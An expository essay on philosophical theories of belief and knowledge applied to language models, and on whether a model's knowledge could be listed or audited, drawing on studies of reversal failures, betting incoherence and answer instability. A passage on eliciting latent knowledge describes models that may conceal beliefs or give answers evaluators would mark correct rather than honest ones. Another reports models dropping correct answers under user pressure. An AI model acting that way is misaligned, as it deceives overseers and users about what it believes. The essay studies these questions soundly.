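# What a Language Model Knows: Philosophical Theories of Belief and Knowledge, and Whether That Knowledge Could Be Listed or Audited

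## What would it mean to list or audit what a language model knows?

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People describe these programs in the words they use for one another, saying, for instance, that a model knows that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it means to say that a person knows something, and they now disagree about machines too.

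Someone responsible for a model may want an inventory, a complete list of what the model knows, or an audit, a procedure for determining, with a known error rate, whether the model knows a given thing or anything of a given kind. For example, a hospital might ask whether a model knows a certain patient's diagnosis from records in its training data. Whether anyone can answer that question depends partly on engineering and partly on what "knows" means.

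A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a procedure feeds the program incomplete passages, compares its prediction of the missing token with the real one, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Later rounds reward good answers. After training, the weights stay fixed. When a user types "The capital of France is", the program turns the tokens into lists of numbers and puts these through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. The numbers produced along the way are called activations and are specific to that input. The result is a probability for every token in the program's vocabulary, calculated without looking up an entry for France. The program picks one token, perhaps "Paris", appends it to the text and, as *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*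 (2025) describes, repeats the process.

The statement that a language model knows Paris is the capital of France could describe several things. It could describe the model's answers, such as producing "Paris" in a quiz, a translation exercise or a holiday plan. It could describe an interpretation of those answers, since an observer who supposes that the model takes Paris to be the capital can predict much of what it will write about France. Or it could describe a structure in the weights, formed by training, that represents the fact.

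Each reading relies on an account of belief. According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to speak, act and reason in certain ways. According to interpretationism, a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) judges that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of the representationalist picture. Representationalism also requires the most of a system's internal structure, so *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses it last of the three.

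All three readings probably give the same verdict for Paris. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports facts on which they may differ. The researchers asked three small models about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer by hand, and for 9% of the questions the probe scored it above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. Someone who takes "knows" to describe answers will say that the model does not know, for example, who wrote a particular book. Someone who takes "knows" to describe internal states can say that the model does know, though with some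 caution, because the probe works only after someone has given the model the author's name, and recognising a name is less demanding than recalling it.

### Propositions, beliefs and credences

If the model knows anything about Paris, it knows a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and can be true or false. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris est la capitale de la France" express the same proposition. Believing, wanting and doubting are propositional attitudes, states that a person or system has towards a proposition. An inventory would have to record both the proposition and the attitude. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI system may believe that a war has occurred or may have a war as its goal, and that the difference is crucial for safety.

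*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that any implicit beliefs a model gets from training would be about statistical correlations between tokens, rather than about things in the world such as Paris, because training aims throughout at predicting tokens. Chalmers replies to a related objection that the best way to predict the next word may well require generally true beliefs about the world, and that later training rewards true answers directly. The paper's argument also infers what a model represents from what its training rewards, and that inference needs its own defence.

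Most beliefs are standing beliefs, which a person holds even when not using them. Chalmers, for example, believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. (Many philosophers call these "dispositional beliefs", though one can accept that they exist without being a dispositionalist.) An occurrent belief is one that is active at a given moment. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode its standing attitudes and its activations would encode its occurrent ones. If so, an inventory of what a model knows is mainly about what the weights encode, whereas experimenters mostly measure the answers or activations that a particular prompt produces.

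Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 for certainty that a proposition is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. On the standard measure, a person has credence 0.75 that a restaurant is open if they would pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. A person can have high credence in a proposition without believing it. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have credence 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open. A token's probability is also different from a credence. The words "My little brother thinks that the capital of France is" may well make "Lyon" more probable as the next token, but they need not change the model's credence about France's capital, if it has one.

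On the textbook analysis, a person knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that these conditions are not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* quotes a much older case of the same kind, in which travellers see a mirage, walk towards it and by luck find real water under a rock at that spot. Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement analysis, but most hold that whoever knows something also believes it, so a list of a model's knowledge would be a list of its beliefs with at least the false ones removed.

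### What an inventory requires

Five conditions have to hold before anyone could draw up such a list.

1. One can tell the items apart.
2. For each item there is a fact about whether it belongs on the list.
3. That fact is stable across contexts, and in particular does not change with the wording of a question.
4. The list is finite, or has a finite basis from which the rest follows, as the theorems of geometry follow from a few axioms.
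5. There is a way to find items that nobody thought to ask about.

A database of world capitals meets all of them. Each row is separate from the others, and the row for France is either in the table or not. The same query returns the same row from one day to the next. The table has a finite number of rows, and a user who has never heard of Tuvalu can print them all and find that its capital is Funafuti.

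A person may fail every one of these conditions. Whether people meet the first depends on a dispute between atomists and holists about the content of beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ani and Sanjay both believe that salmon are fish. Ani, who doesn't know that whales are mammals, believes that whales are fish too, and Sanjay doesn't. Atomists say that the two share a belief about salmon. Holists say that the content of a belief depends on many of the beliefs around it, so Ani's and Sanjay's beliefs about salmon differ slightly, and two people will rarely believe exactly the same thing. If the holists are right, nobody can fully understand one entry on the list without reading many of the others.

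Anyone listing what a model knows would also have to decide how finely to divide propositions. Some philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) in which it is true. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on this view the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 seems to be the same as the belief that the cosine of 0 is 1, and the list would need only one entry for all mathematical truths. Many philosophers count this against the view.

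As for the second condition, a small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" with little idea of what a doctor is, and some years later understands it fully. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, developing an example of Daniel Dennett's, suggested that somewhere in between the child "sort of" believes it. A list that marks each belief only as present or absent can't record this partial belief.

Experimenters can test the third condition on language models. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks, generated rewordings, filtered out those that changed the meaning and put the rest to 13 models. They removed random sampling from the models' output so that only the wording varied. Overall scores usually moved by no more than about five percentage points, but individual answers varied much more. On up to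 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across the wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings drew conflicting answers. The researchers therefore distinguish the share of questions that a model answers correctly on at least one wording from the share that it answers correctly on all of them. Somebody compiling an inventory of what a model knows would have to choose between these two standards, and the results don't show which is right.

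The strongest models in that study were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B, and there is evidence that stronger models are more coherent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease; games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the one secretly assigned to be the werewolf; and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the responses, treated it as the model's credence, and used it to predict the other responses. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were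 much less accurate for weaker models. These models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision not described as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

These results bear on credence more than on stored facts. The prompts in Smolin and Wilder's study describe a case and ask for a judgment on it, whereas a trivia question asks for something the model must have retained from training. A model could give steady answers to one kind of question and not the other. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with which piece of reasoning the model had written. A list of beliefs would therefore differ depending on whether it covered the weights alone or the weights plus one particular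 conversation.

Chalmers's proposal for "thought logging" is the closest thing to an inventory in the philosophical literature. A second system would take in the computational facts about a model and produce a running list of its attitudes, such as a chess program's goal of winning and its credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. Chalmers grants that a full log may be impossible, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, and he suggests logging only the active or the most significant attitudes. The fifth condition gives him more trouble, because researchers who use probes have to choose a proposition before they start. To find out whether a model trained on the board game Othello represents a black tile on square e4, for example, they train a probe on positions with and without one. This method can check propositions already on a list, but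 it can't find new ones to add.

### What an audit requires

An auditor checking for a single item can do without most of this. An examiner can find out whether a student knows the capital of Austria without a theory of how many other beliefs the student has. The auditor needs a well-defined item, a fact of the matter about whether the model knows it, and a test with measured rates of false positives and false negatives. An audit for a kind of item, such as "anything about making nerve agents", also needs part of the fifth condition, because that category has no fixed membership.

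Gekhman and colleagues give a precise criterion for whether a model knows a single fact. They write the fact as a triple, such as (France, capital, Paris), and consider all wordings of the corresponding question and all pairs of a correct answer ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and a plausible wrong one ("London"). A scoring method gives each answer a number based on either the model's output probabilities or its internal states. For one wording, the degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The degree of knowledge of the fact, K, is the average over all wordings, and only K = 1 counts as perfect knowledge. For example, if there were two wordings and four pairs, and the correct answer scored higher in all four pairs for one wording and in three for the other, K would be (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875.

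This definition makes stability part of knowing. The experiment did not test stability, because the researchers used only one wording per question to save computation. The result also depends heavily on the scoring method. Scores from internal states showed on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than scores from output probabilities, ranging from 14% more for a Llama model to 57% more for a Gemma model. An auditor therefore has to choose and justify a scoring method for an error rate to be meaningful.

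The simplest audit would be to ask the model what it knows. Asking people fails when they have a motive to conceal what they think. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong, for example, had every reason to say otherwise. Training may not rule out such concealment in a model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. In the paper's example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot check answers about sunshine against the truth. Training may produce a system that reports its own best estimate, or one that gives whatever answer the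 evaluators would mark as correct. As long as the evaluators make no mistakes, both systems get full marks.

The theorem is about certainty, so it does not rule out a procedure that gives the right result 95 times in 100. It also leaves open methods that examine weights or activations. The auditor of a model has an advantage over the auditor of a person because a developer can copy every weight, record every activation and ask the same question a thousand times. But an auditor with no independent way to check what the model believes about sunshine cannot count the mistakes in its reports, and so cannot give an error rate.

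## Is believing something a matter of being disposed to speak and act in certain ways?

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions. Dry salt, for example, still has a disposition to dissolve in water. Dispositionalists think that believing something consists in having certain dispositions, whereas most people would regard these as signs of the belief. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France will say so if asked, will be surprised to hear that the French parliament sits in Lyon, and will book a train to Paris if they have business with a ministry.

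If believing something is a matter of being disposed to speak and act in certain ways, finding out what a machine believes doesn't require understanding its internal workings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view's appeal with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. Even though nobody knows what is in his head, it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

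The traditional version identifies a belief with one or more dispositions to behave. Its best-known defenders are Richard Braithwaite, writing in the 1930s, and Ruth Barcan Marcus, writing in 1990. Philosophers most often cite the disposition to agree when someone states the proposition. Marcus's formula is broader and says that a person believes something if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were true.

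### Chisholm's objection and the liberal reply

Marcus's mention of desires points to the main difficulty, which goes back to Roderick Chisholm in 1957. A person who believes that it will rain tends to take an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep off rain and want to stay dry. Someone who likes getting wet can have the same belief and leave the umbrella at home. A philosopher who tries to say which behaviour goes with the belief must therefore mention other beliefs and desires, which the theory was supposed to explain in terms of behaviour.

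The objection applies to language models too. A model that tends to write "Paris" in a geography quiz will write "Lyon" in a story if the user has asked for France to have a different capital. To infer what the model believes from its answers, an observer has to assume something about what it is trying to do.

One response is to define beliefs and desires together. Robert Stalnaker held that someone believes a proposition if they tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if that proposition and their other beliefs were true. He defined desire by a matching formula, so behaviour defines the two states only as a pair. *AI Wellbeing* applies this to language agents, programs that combine a language model with written files of memories and goals. It describes one such agent in a simulated town, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited other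 residents and asked what activities they would like. Because the goal is on file, an observer can work out which beliefs would make sense of the invitations. With a model that has no such file, the observer has less evidence to work from.

Liberal dispositionalists include other mental states in their description of the dispositions, and so give up trying to reduce belief to behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, distinguishes three sorts of disposition, using the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this is disposed to refuse to wear them (behaviour), to think less of a friend's taste on seeing the friend in a pair (a change in other mental states, which Schwitzgebel calls cognitive), and to feel revolted (a conscious experience). These dispositions hold only other things being equal, since a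 tactful person won't express the opinion to a friend who has just bought some.

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert's brain produces certain behaviour and feelings, but being an extravert is a matter of behaving and feeling that way, so a creature with a very different brain could be just as extraverted. Beliefs, like traits, can also be partial or mixed. When someone has only some of the dispositions that go with believing a proposition, Schwitzgebel treats them as an in-between case, in which it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't.

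Being in between is different from being unsure. Someone with credence 0.5 that it will rain may have consistent dispositions: they say "maybe", accept bets at suitable odds and pack a light coat. An in-between believer has dispositions that conflict, and may say it will certainly rain but still plan a picnic for that day.

### Whether the dispositions have to include conscious experience

*AI Wellbeing* calls a version of dispositionalism wide if it requires a believer to be disposed to have conscious experiences, and narrow if it doesn't. Stalnaker's and Marcus's versions are narrow, and Schwitzgebel's is wide.

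On narrow versions of dispositionalism such as Stalnaker's or Marcus's, even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs, if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject these versions. A narrow dispositionalist could also require bodily action, in which case a program that only produces text would have no beliefs, however well it answered questions.

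On Schwitzgebel's wide version, a system with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer. He argues that people who ask what a friend thinks also want to know what the friend silently feels and judges. He adds that most of us would hesitate to say that someone believed dungarees were hideous if they showed all the outward behaviour of that belief but felt delight at the sight of them. *AI Wellbeing* replies that we could plausibly know that an advanced alien species had beliefs while remaining unsure whether its members were conscious. The two examples are compatible, because Schwitzgebel's involves an experience that conflicts with the behaviour, while the aliens may have no experience at all. The argument for counting experience when it is present is therefore stronger than the argument for requiring it.

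Since nobody can settle whether models are conscious, Schwitzgebel proposes a substitute, "belief*", that leaves out conscious experience. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often mentions it when relevant, rarely denies it or claims not to know, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps doing all this unless it gets new evidence. For practical purposes, this is a narrow theory.

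In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, and then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27. He judged that models of that time had no belief* about such matters, though they probably had one about Paris.

### One proposition, eight tests

Consider the proposition that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, and an imaginary model with the following results.

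| Test | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Asks who Tom Cruise's mother is | Pass |
| Paraphrase | Asks for the name of the woman who gave birth to him | Pass |
| Translation | Asks the direct question in French | Pass |
| Reversed question | Asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is | Fail: the model doesn't recognise the name |
| Inference | Asks for the mother of the actor who played Maverick in *Top Gun* | Pass |
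| Bet | Offers, for 75 cents, a ticket worth a dollar if the proposition is true | Pass: the model buys it |
| Plan | Requests a chapter outline for a biography of Cruise | Pass: Pfeiffer is in the chapter on his parents |
| Challenge | Replies "That's wrong" to the direct answer | Fail: the model names someone else |

A traditional dispositionalist who identifies belief with the disposition to agree can conclude from the answer to the direct question alone that the model believes the proposition. A dispositionalist who follows Marcus has to decide whether a person who acted as if Pfeiffer were Cruise's mother would also answer the reversed question. Presumably they would, in which case the model falls short of belief on Marcus's view because it fails to answer that question.

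A liberal dispositionalist of the narrow sort would call the model an in-between case, though close to believing. Schwitzgebel recommends ascribing a belief* whenever the ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand. It is good enough for someone writing a quiz about film stars, but it would badly mislead a genealogist who starts from parents' names and looks for their children. The failed challenge counts against the model because a stranger's bare "That's wrong" is hardly evidence. If the user had produced a birth certificate naming another woman, the model would have passed by changing its answer.

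A wide dispositionalist agrees about the behaviour and adds that even eight passes would have left the model an in-between case unless it is conscious.

None of them should treat six out of eight as a measurement. If the tester adds ten more languages and the model passes in all of them, the score rises to 16 out of 18, but the genealogist is no better off. The score depends on which tests somebody chooses, so an auditor needs to know which ones the model failed.

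### Reversed questions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the failure on the reversed question in *The Reversal Curse*. They gave GPT-3 extra training on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Each fact came in 30 wordings, with the name and the description always in the same order. When the training sentences began with the description, the largest version of GPT-3 supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they began with the name, it did so 0% of the time, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

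The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a parent for 79% of requests about 1,000 celebrities, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. For example, if a user writes that A is B, GPT-4 can work out that B is A.

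Later research has found a likely cause and some remedies. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to word order in training rather than a failure to grasp that "parent of" and "child of" are inverses. When the training text contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for a model with a billion weights and raised its success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%.

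Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, changed the training task instead, hiding parts of each sentence and training models to fill them in. On the invented celebrities, two versions of this method reached 86.4% and 45.0% on reversed questions, compared with almost zero for ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 0% if the hidden part never included the name that the reversed question asks for. The researchers also found signs that the successful models store the two directions as separate entries. A dispositionalist can accept this, because a model that reliably answers both questions has both dispositions, whatever internal arrangement produces them.

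This should matter more to someone trying to list what a model knows. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" seem to report a single fact, which would take one line in a list of facts but at least two in a list of dispositions, because a model can have one disposition without the other.

### Reports, bets and decisions

People expect someone who gives rain a 70% chance to bet accordingly. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bet in line with their own probabilities. They took open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, obtained each model's probability for the event, and then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 60% should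 bet that the event will happen. No model chose the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models often chose the other side in a majority of cases.

Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so ignorance of betting doesn't explain the result. Deference to the market doesn't explain it easily either. A bettor who moves from 70% towards the market's 60% has a reason to bet less, but none to switch sides. The models' bets were also fairly consistent. When the researchers changed the goal from maximising expected winnings to a more cautious one, the directions of the bets still correlated at around 85 to 90%. The models had stable dispositions to bet and to report probabilities, but the two conflicted. In such cases, a dispositionalist will call the model an in-between case, and may doubt that there is any fact about which disposition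 shows what it really believes.

Pal and colleagues also tested how models respond to new evidence. They gave each model part of a patient's record, asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. Bayes' theorem determines what the second probability should be, given the first and the model's own estimates of how likely the new evidence is with and without the disease. The typical gap between that figure and the model's second answer ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The extra information generally made the predictions worse.

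Chisholm's objection applies to the betting results, because an odd bet may reflect an odd desire rather than an odd belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the objection. It derives two conditions that reported probabilities should meet if they are the beliefs behind an agent's decisions, almost regardless of what the agent wants.

1. The report leaves nothing out. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in one group and not in the other. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often, its decisions contain information that its reports lack.
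2. Decisions follow the report. As the reported probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards the actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

The researchers tested four model settings on four diagnostic tasks, asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. All 16 combinations failed a statistical test of the first condition, but by different amounts. The researchers measured the size of the failure by how much better they could predict a model's decision from its reported probability once they also knew whether the patient was really ill. For GPT-5, this improvement ranged from 3 to 16% across the four tasks with minimal reasoning, and from 0.2 to 12% with high reasoning. GPT-5 with high reasoning also met the second condition on every task, whereas Llama 4 Scout significantly violated it on the diabetes task in half of the comparisons between "yes"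 and "no" diagnoses.

The method assumes that the agent's preferences depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. A model with a policy of diagnosing older patients more readily would break that assumption. When the researchers allowed for the other details in the record, the discrepancy shrank in most cases but remained significant in 12 of the 16.

The most recent results are better still for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder, who inferred a single credence from many responses, also tested whether that credence carried over to new kinds of decision. They fitted their statistical model to two ways of posing a decision, for example as a probability threshold and as a cost of errors, and used it to predict responses to a third, such as a bet. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed highly accurate. The probability these models gave when asked directly had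 over 90% of the predictive power of the credence inferred from all their other responses. The bets didn't set the model's estimate against a market price, so an easier task may partly explain the contrast with Pal and colleagues' results. But it can't explain why weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study were so much less coherent.

### Repetition and pressure

A model's own earlier answers can change its later ones. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer each of 50 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks many times in a row, adding each answer to the text the model read before the next. A coherent forecaster's probabilities may move over time, but not in a direction the forecaster could have predicted. In the paper's main example, the average probabilities for the options moved steadily over roughly the first five answers and then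 settled.

Kim and colleagues describe the settled state as the model's true belief, but their accuracy figures make that hard to accept without qualification. On commonsense questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked once, and 50% of the time when the researchers scored its long runs of answers. Accuracy returned to 78% when they first put five independently drawn answers into the prompt. A dispositionalist can accept all three figures as facts about what the model does in different situations, but needs a further reason to count one of these behaviors as the belief. The fact that the model settles into a state is not obviously a good reason.

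Pressure from a user has a similar effect. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were incorrect and checked whether they held more firmly to the answers they were more confident in. On a scale from −1 to +1, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, meaning that the more confident it was, the more readily it gave way. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) applies sustained pressure to basic commitments in science, history, geography, biology and mathematics, without offering evidence against the particular claim. Most models abandoned some of these commitments. Some recent models were steadier but eventually gave way too.

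Sometimes a model seems never to have had the disposition its answers suggest. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model played a version of twenty questions in which it secretly picked a target and answered yes or no to the user's guesses. The target shifted from turn to turn unless it was written into the conversation. Each answer looked as if the model had a target in mind, and only a comparison across turns showed that it had not kept to one.

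### Masked dispositions

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break if someone drops it. Philosophers say that the foam masks its disposition to break. Dispositionalists can use masking to explain cases in which someone's behaviour doesn't match their beliefs. A newly paralysed person who believes that it is raining doesn't reach for an umbrella, and an actor rehearsing the part of a man who adores plaid dungarees praises them all day. Neither has lost a belief, but something is interfering with its expression.

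A model's dispositions can be masked too. A model trained to refuse questions about private individuals may fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son only because of that training, and an auditor who counted the refusal as ignorance would record a false negative. But someone could explain away any failed test by claiming a mask, so the claim needs independent evidence of interference, such as doctors have for paralysis. There is no such evidence for the models in the reversal experiments. They were not trained to withhold the names, and they assigned the right name no higher probability than a wrong one.

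Knowledge that a model stops showing after training meant to remove it can sometimes return, which raises the question of whether the model had it all along. If rewording the prompt brings it back, the model is like a glass packed in foam, because its weights are the same as before and only the situation has changed. If it takes further training, the case is less clear. A model doesn't know a fact just because someone could teach it, just as a heap of sand isn't fragile because a glassmaker could turn it into a vase. Many cases fall in between, such as a model that relearns a removed fact from far less material than it would need to learn a new one. Dispositionalism doesn't determine where to draw the line. An auditor who certifies that a model no longer knows something should therefore state which changes to the prompt and the weights the certificate covers.

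### What the list would contain

On this account, each line of an inventory would be a conditional statement about how the model responds in a test situation. One line might be "If a user asks in English, at the start of a conversation, who Tom Cruise's mother is, the model answers 'Mary Lee Pfeiffer' with probability 0.97." Other lines would cover the same question in French, the reversed question (who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is), the question after five earlier answers, and the question after a user has said "That's wrong". A single entry in an ordinary list of beliefs would become a long table, which may include wrong answers as well as right ones.

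An auditor can work with part of such a table by choosing the situations that matter for the purpose, testing them and reporting the results, though how well a sample represents the untested situations is a separate problem. Someone compiling a full inventory has no such stopping point, because the relevant dispositions, Schwitzgebel writes, "are not a finitely specifiable set". He gives the example of someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous and puts them on to repel an unwanted suitor. Anyone can recognise, when the situation comes up, that a person with that belief might wear them, but nobody would have thought to list it beforehand.

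Unlike a person, a model has a maximum input length and a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>500</sup> prompts of exactly 100 tokens. The weights determine the model's probabilities for every one of them, so in a sense a finite file already contains all the conditionals. But the file doesn't mark which prompts concern Tom Cruise's mother, or which responses to them would count as believing that she is Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

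## Is a belief whatever best makes sense of behaviour?

To decide which of a model's responses express a belief, interpretationists look for the combination of beliefs and desires that best explains all the responses together. Like dispositionalists, they consider what a system does and would do, but they don't match each belief with its own set of dispositions. Chisholm's umbrella example is therefore no problem for the view, because an interpreter can attribute a liking for getting wet along with the belief that it is raining.

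### Three ways to predict behaviour

Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what something will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each. Taking the physical stance means relying on the laws of nature, as when we predict a diver's path to the water from the way heavy objects fall. Taking the design stance means assuming that a thing has a function and will perform it, as when we predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. When Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on food, an observer can make sense of these actions by supposing that she believes a hurricane may be coming. Physics and biology are little help in seeing what the actions have in common.

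On Dennett's view, to have beliefs is to behave in ways that the intentional stance captures fairly simply and the other stances don't. A sophisticated chess program would count as having beliefs if an opponent could predict its moves by supposing it wants to protect its queen.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give a rough standard for how good the explanation has to be. It must be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predict accurately enough across a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't meet this standard. This is about as simple as an explanation by gravity, but it would wrongly lead us to expect an apple on a table to roll off. Explaining why a person buys coffee by their beliefs and desires does meet the standard, since an explanation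 in terms of their cells would be far more complicated and not much more accurate.

Some versions of the view may still imply that thermometers have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* cites the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough to have beliefs, and supplemented interpretationism, which adds background conditions. Someone who doubts that machines have beliefs could accept the supplemented version and argue that models fail one of the conditions, but would have to explain why that condition matters.

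### Beliefs as patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs with centres of gravity, though this account may make them sound more like convenient fictions. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, but physicists use it because it helps describe real forces. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

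To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett uses a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can describe the bars (ten rows of ninety dots, each with ten black, then ten white, and so on) and list the exceptions. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone has thought of it. As stray dots are added, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot record and there is no pattern left.

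A table of a model's responses to every prompt would be like the dot-by-dot record. A reader could reconstruct many rows of the table from the short description "The model believes that Paris is the capital of France."

But two good descriptions of the same behaviour can compete. Suppose a model names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son. One interpreter may attribute the belief that she is his mother and treat the failure as noise. Another may attribute only an ability to get from his name to hers, which leaves fewer exceptions. The first description is simpler but less accurate. Both can pass Dennett's test, which doesn't settle how much accuracy an interpreter should give up for simplicity.

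### Interpretation from scratch

Heddy's neighbours already know her language and roughly what she wants. In a thought experiment he called radical interpretation, Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker without that knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and can observe which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. For example, the speaker might hold "Es regnet" true whenever it is raining nearby. People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, so the interpreter has to work out both from one kind of evidence.

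Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely rational and shares most of the interpreter's beliefs, which the interpreter takes to be largely true. If the speaker says "Es regnet" when it is raining, the interpreter guesses that the speaker believes it is raining and that the sentence means that it is. The interpreter then checks this guess against other sentences containing the same words. Charity allows for mistakes, since a false belief sometimes makes better sense of what a person does, but the interpreter could not begin without some assumption of this kind.

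In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gave the interpreter much more information, namely every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, the charges of his particles and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis wanted to know how far these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, rather than to propose a practical method. He suggested six principles that connect them. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter attributes to Karl the beliefs that we would have had in his place. The rationalization principle requires his beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. The other four concern language. For example, what Karl is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes, unless he has a reason for secrecy.

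Lewis's version of charity suits machines better than a plain demand for agreement, because it considers how a person's evidence and training may have led them into understandable errors. A model's evidence is mostly its training text. If that text repeats a popular mistake, a charitable interpreter should expect the model to share it.

Chalmers adapts Lewis's project to computers. His interpreter starts from relevant facts about a network's environment and from computational facts, including the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. A model's developer has nearly all the computational facts but has no full theory of how to work out the model's beliefs and desires from them.

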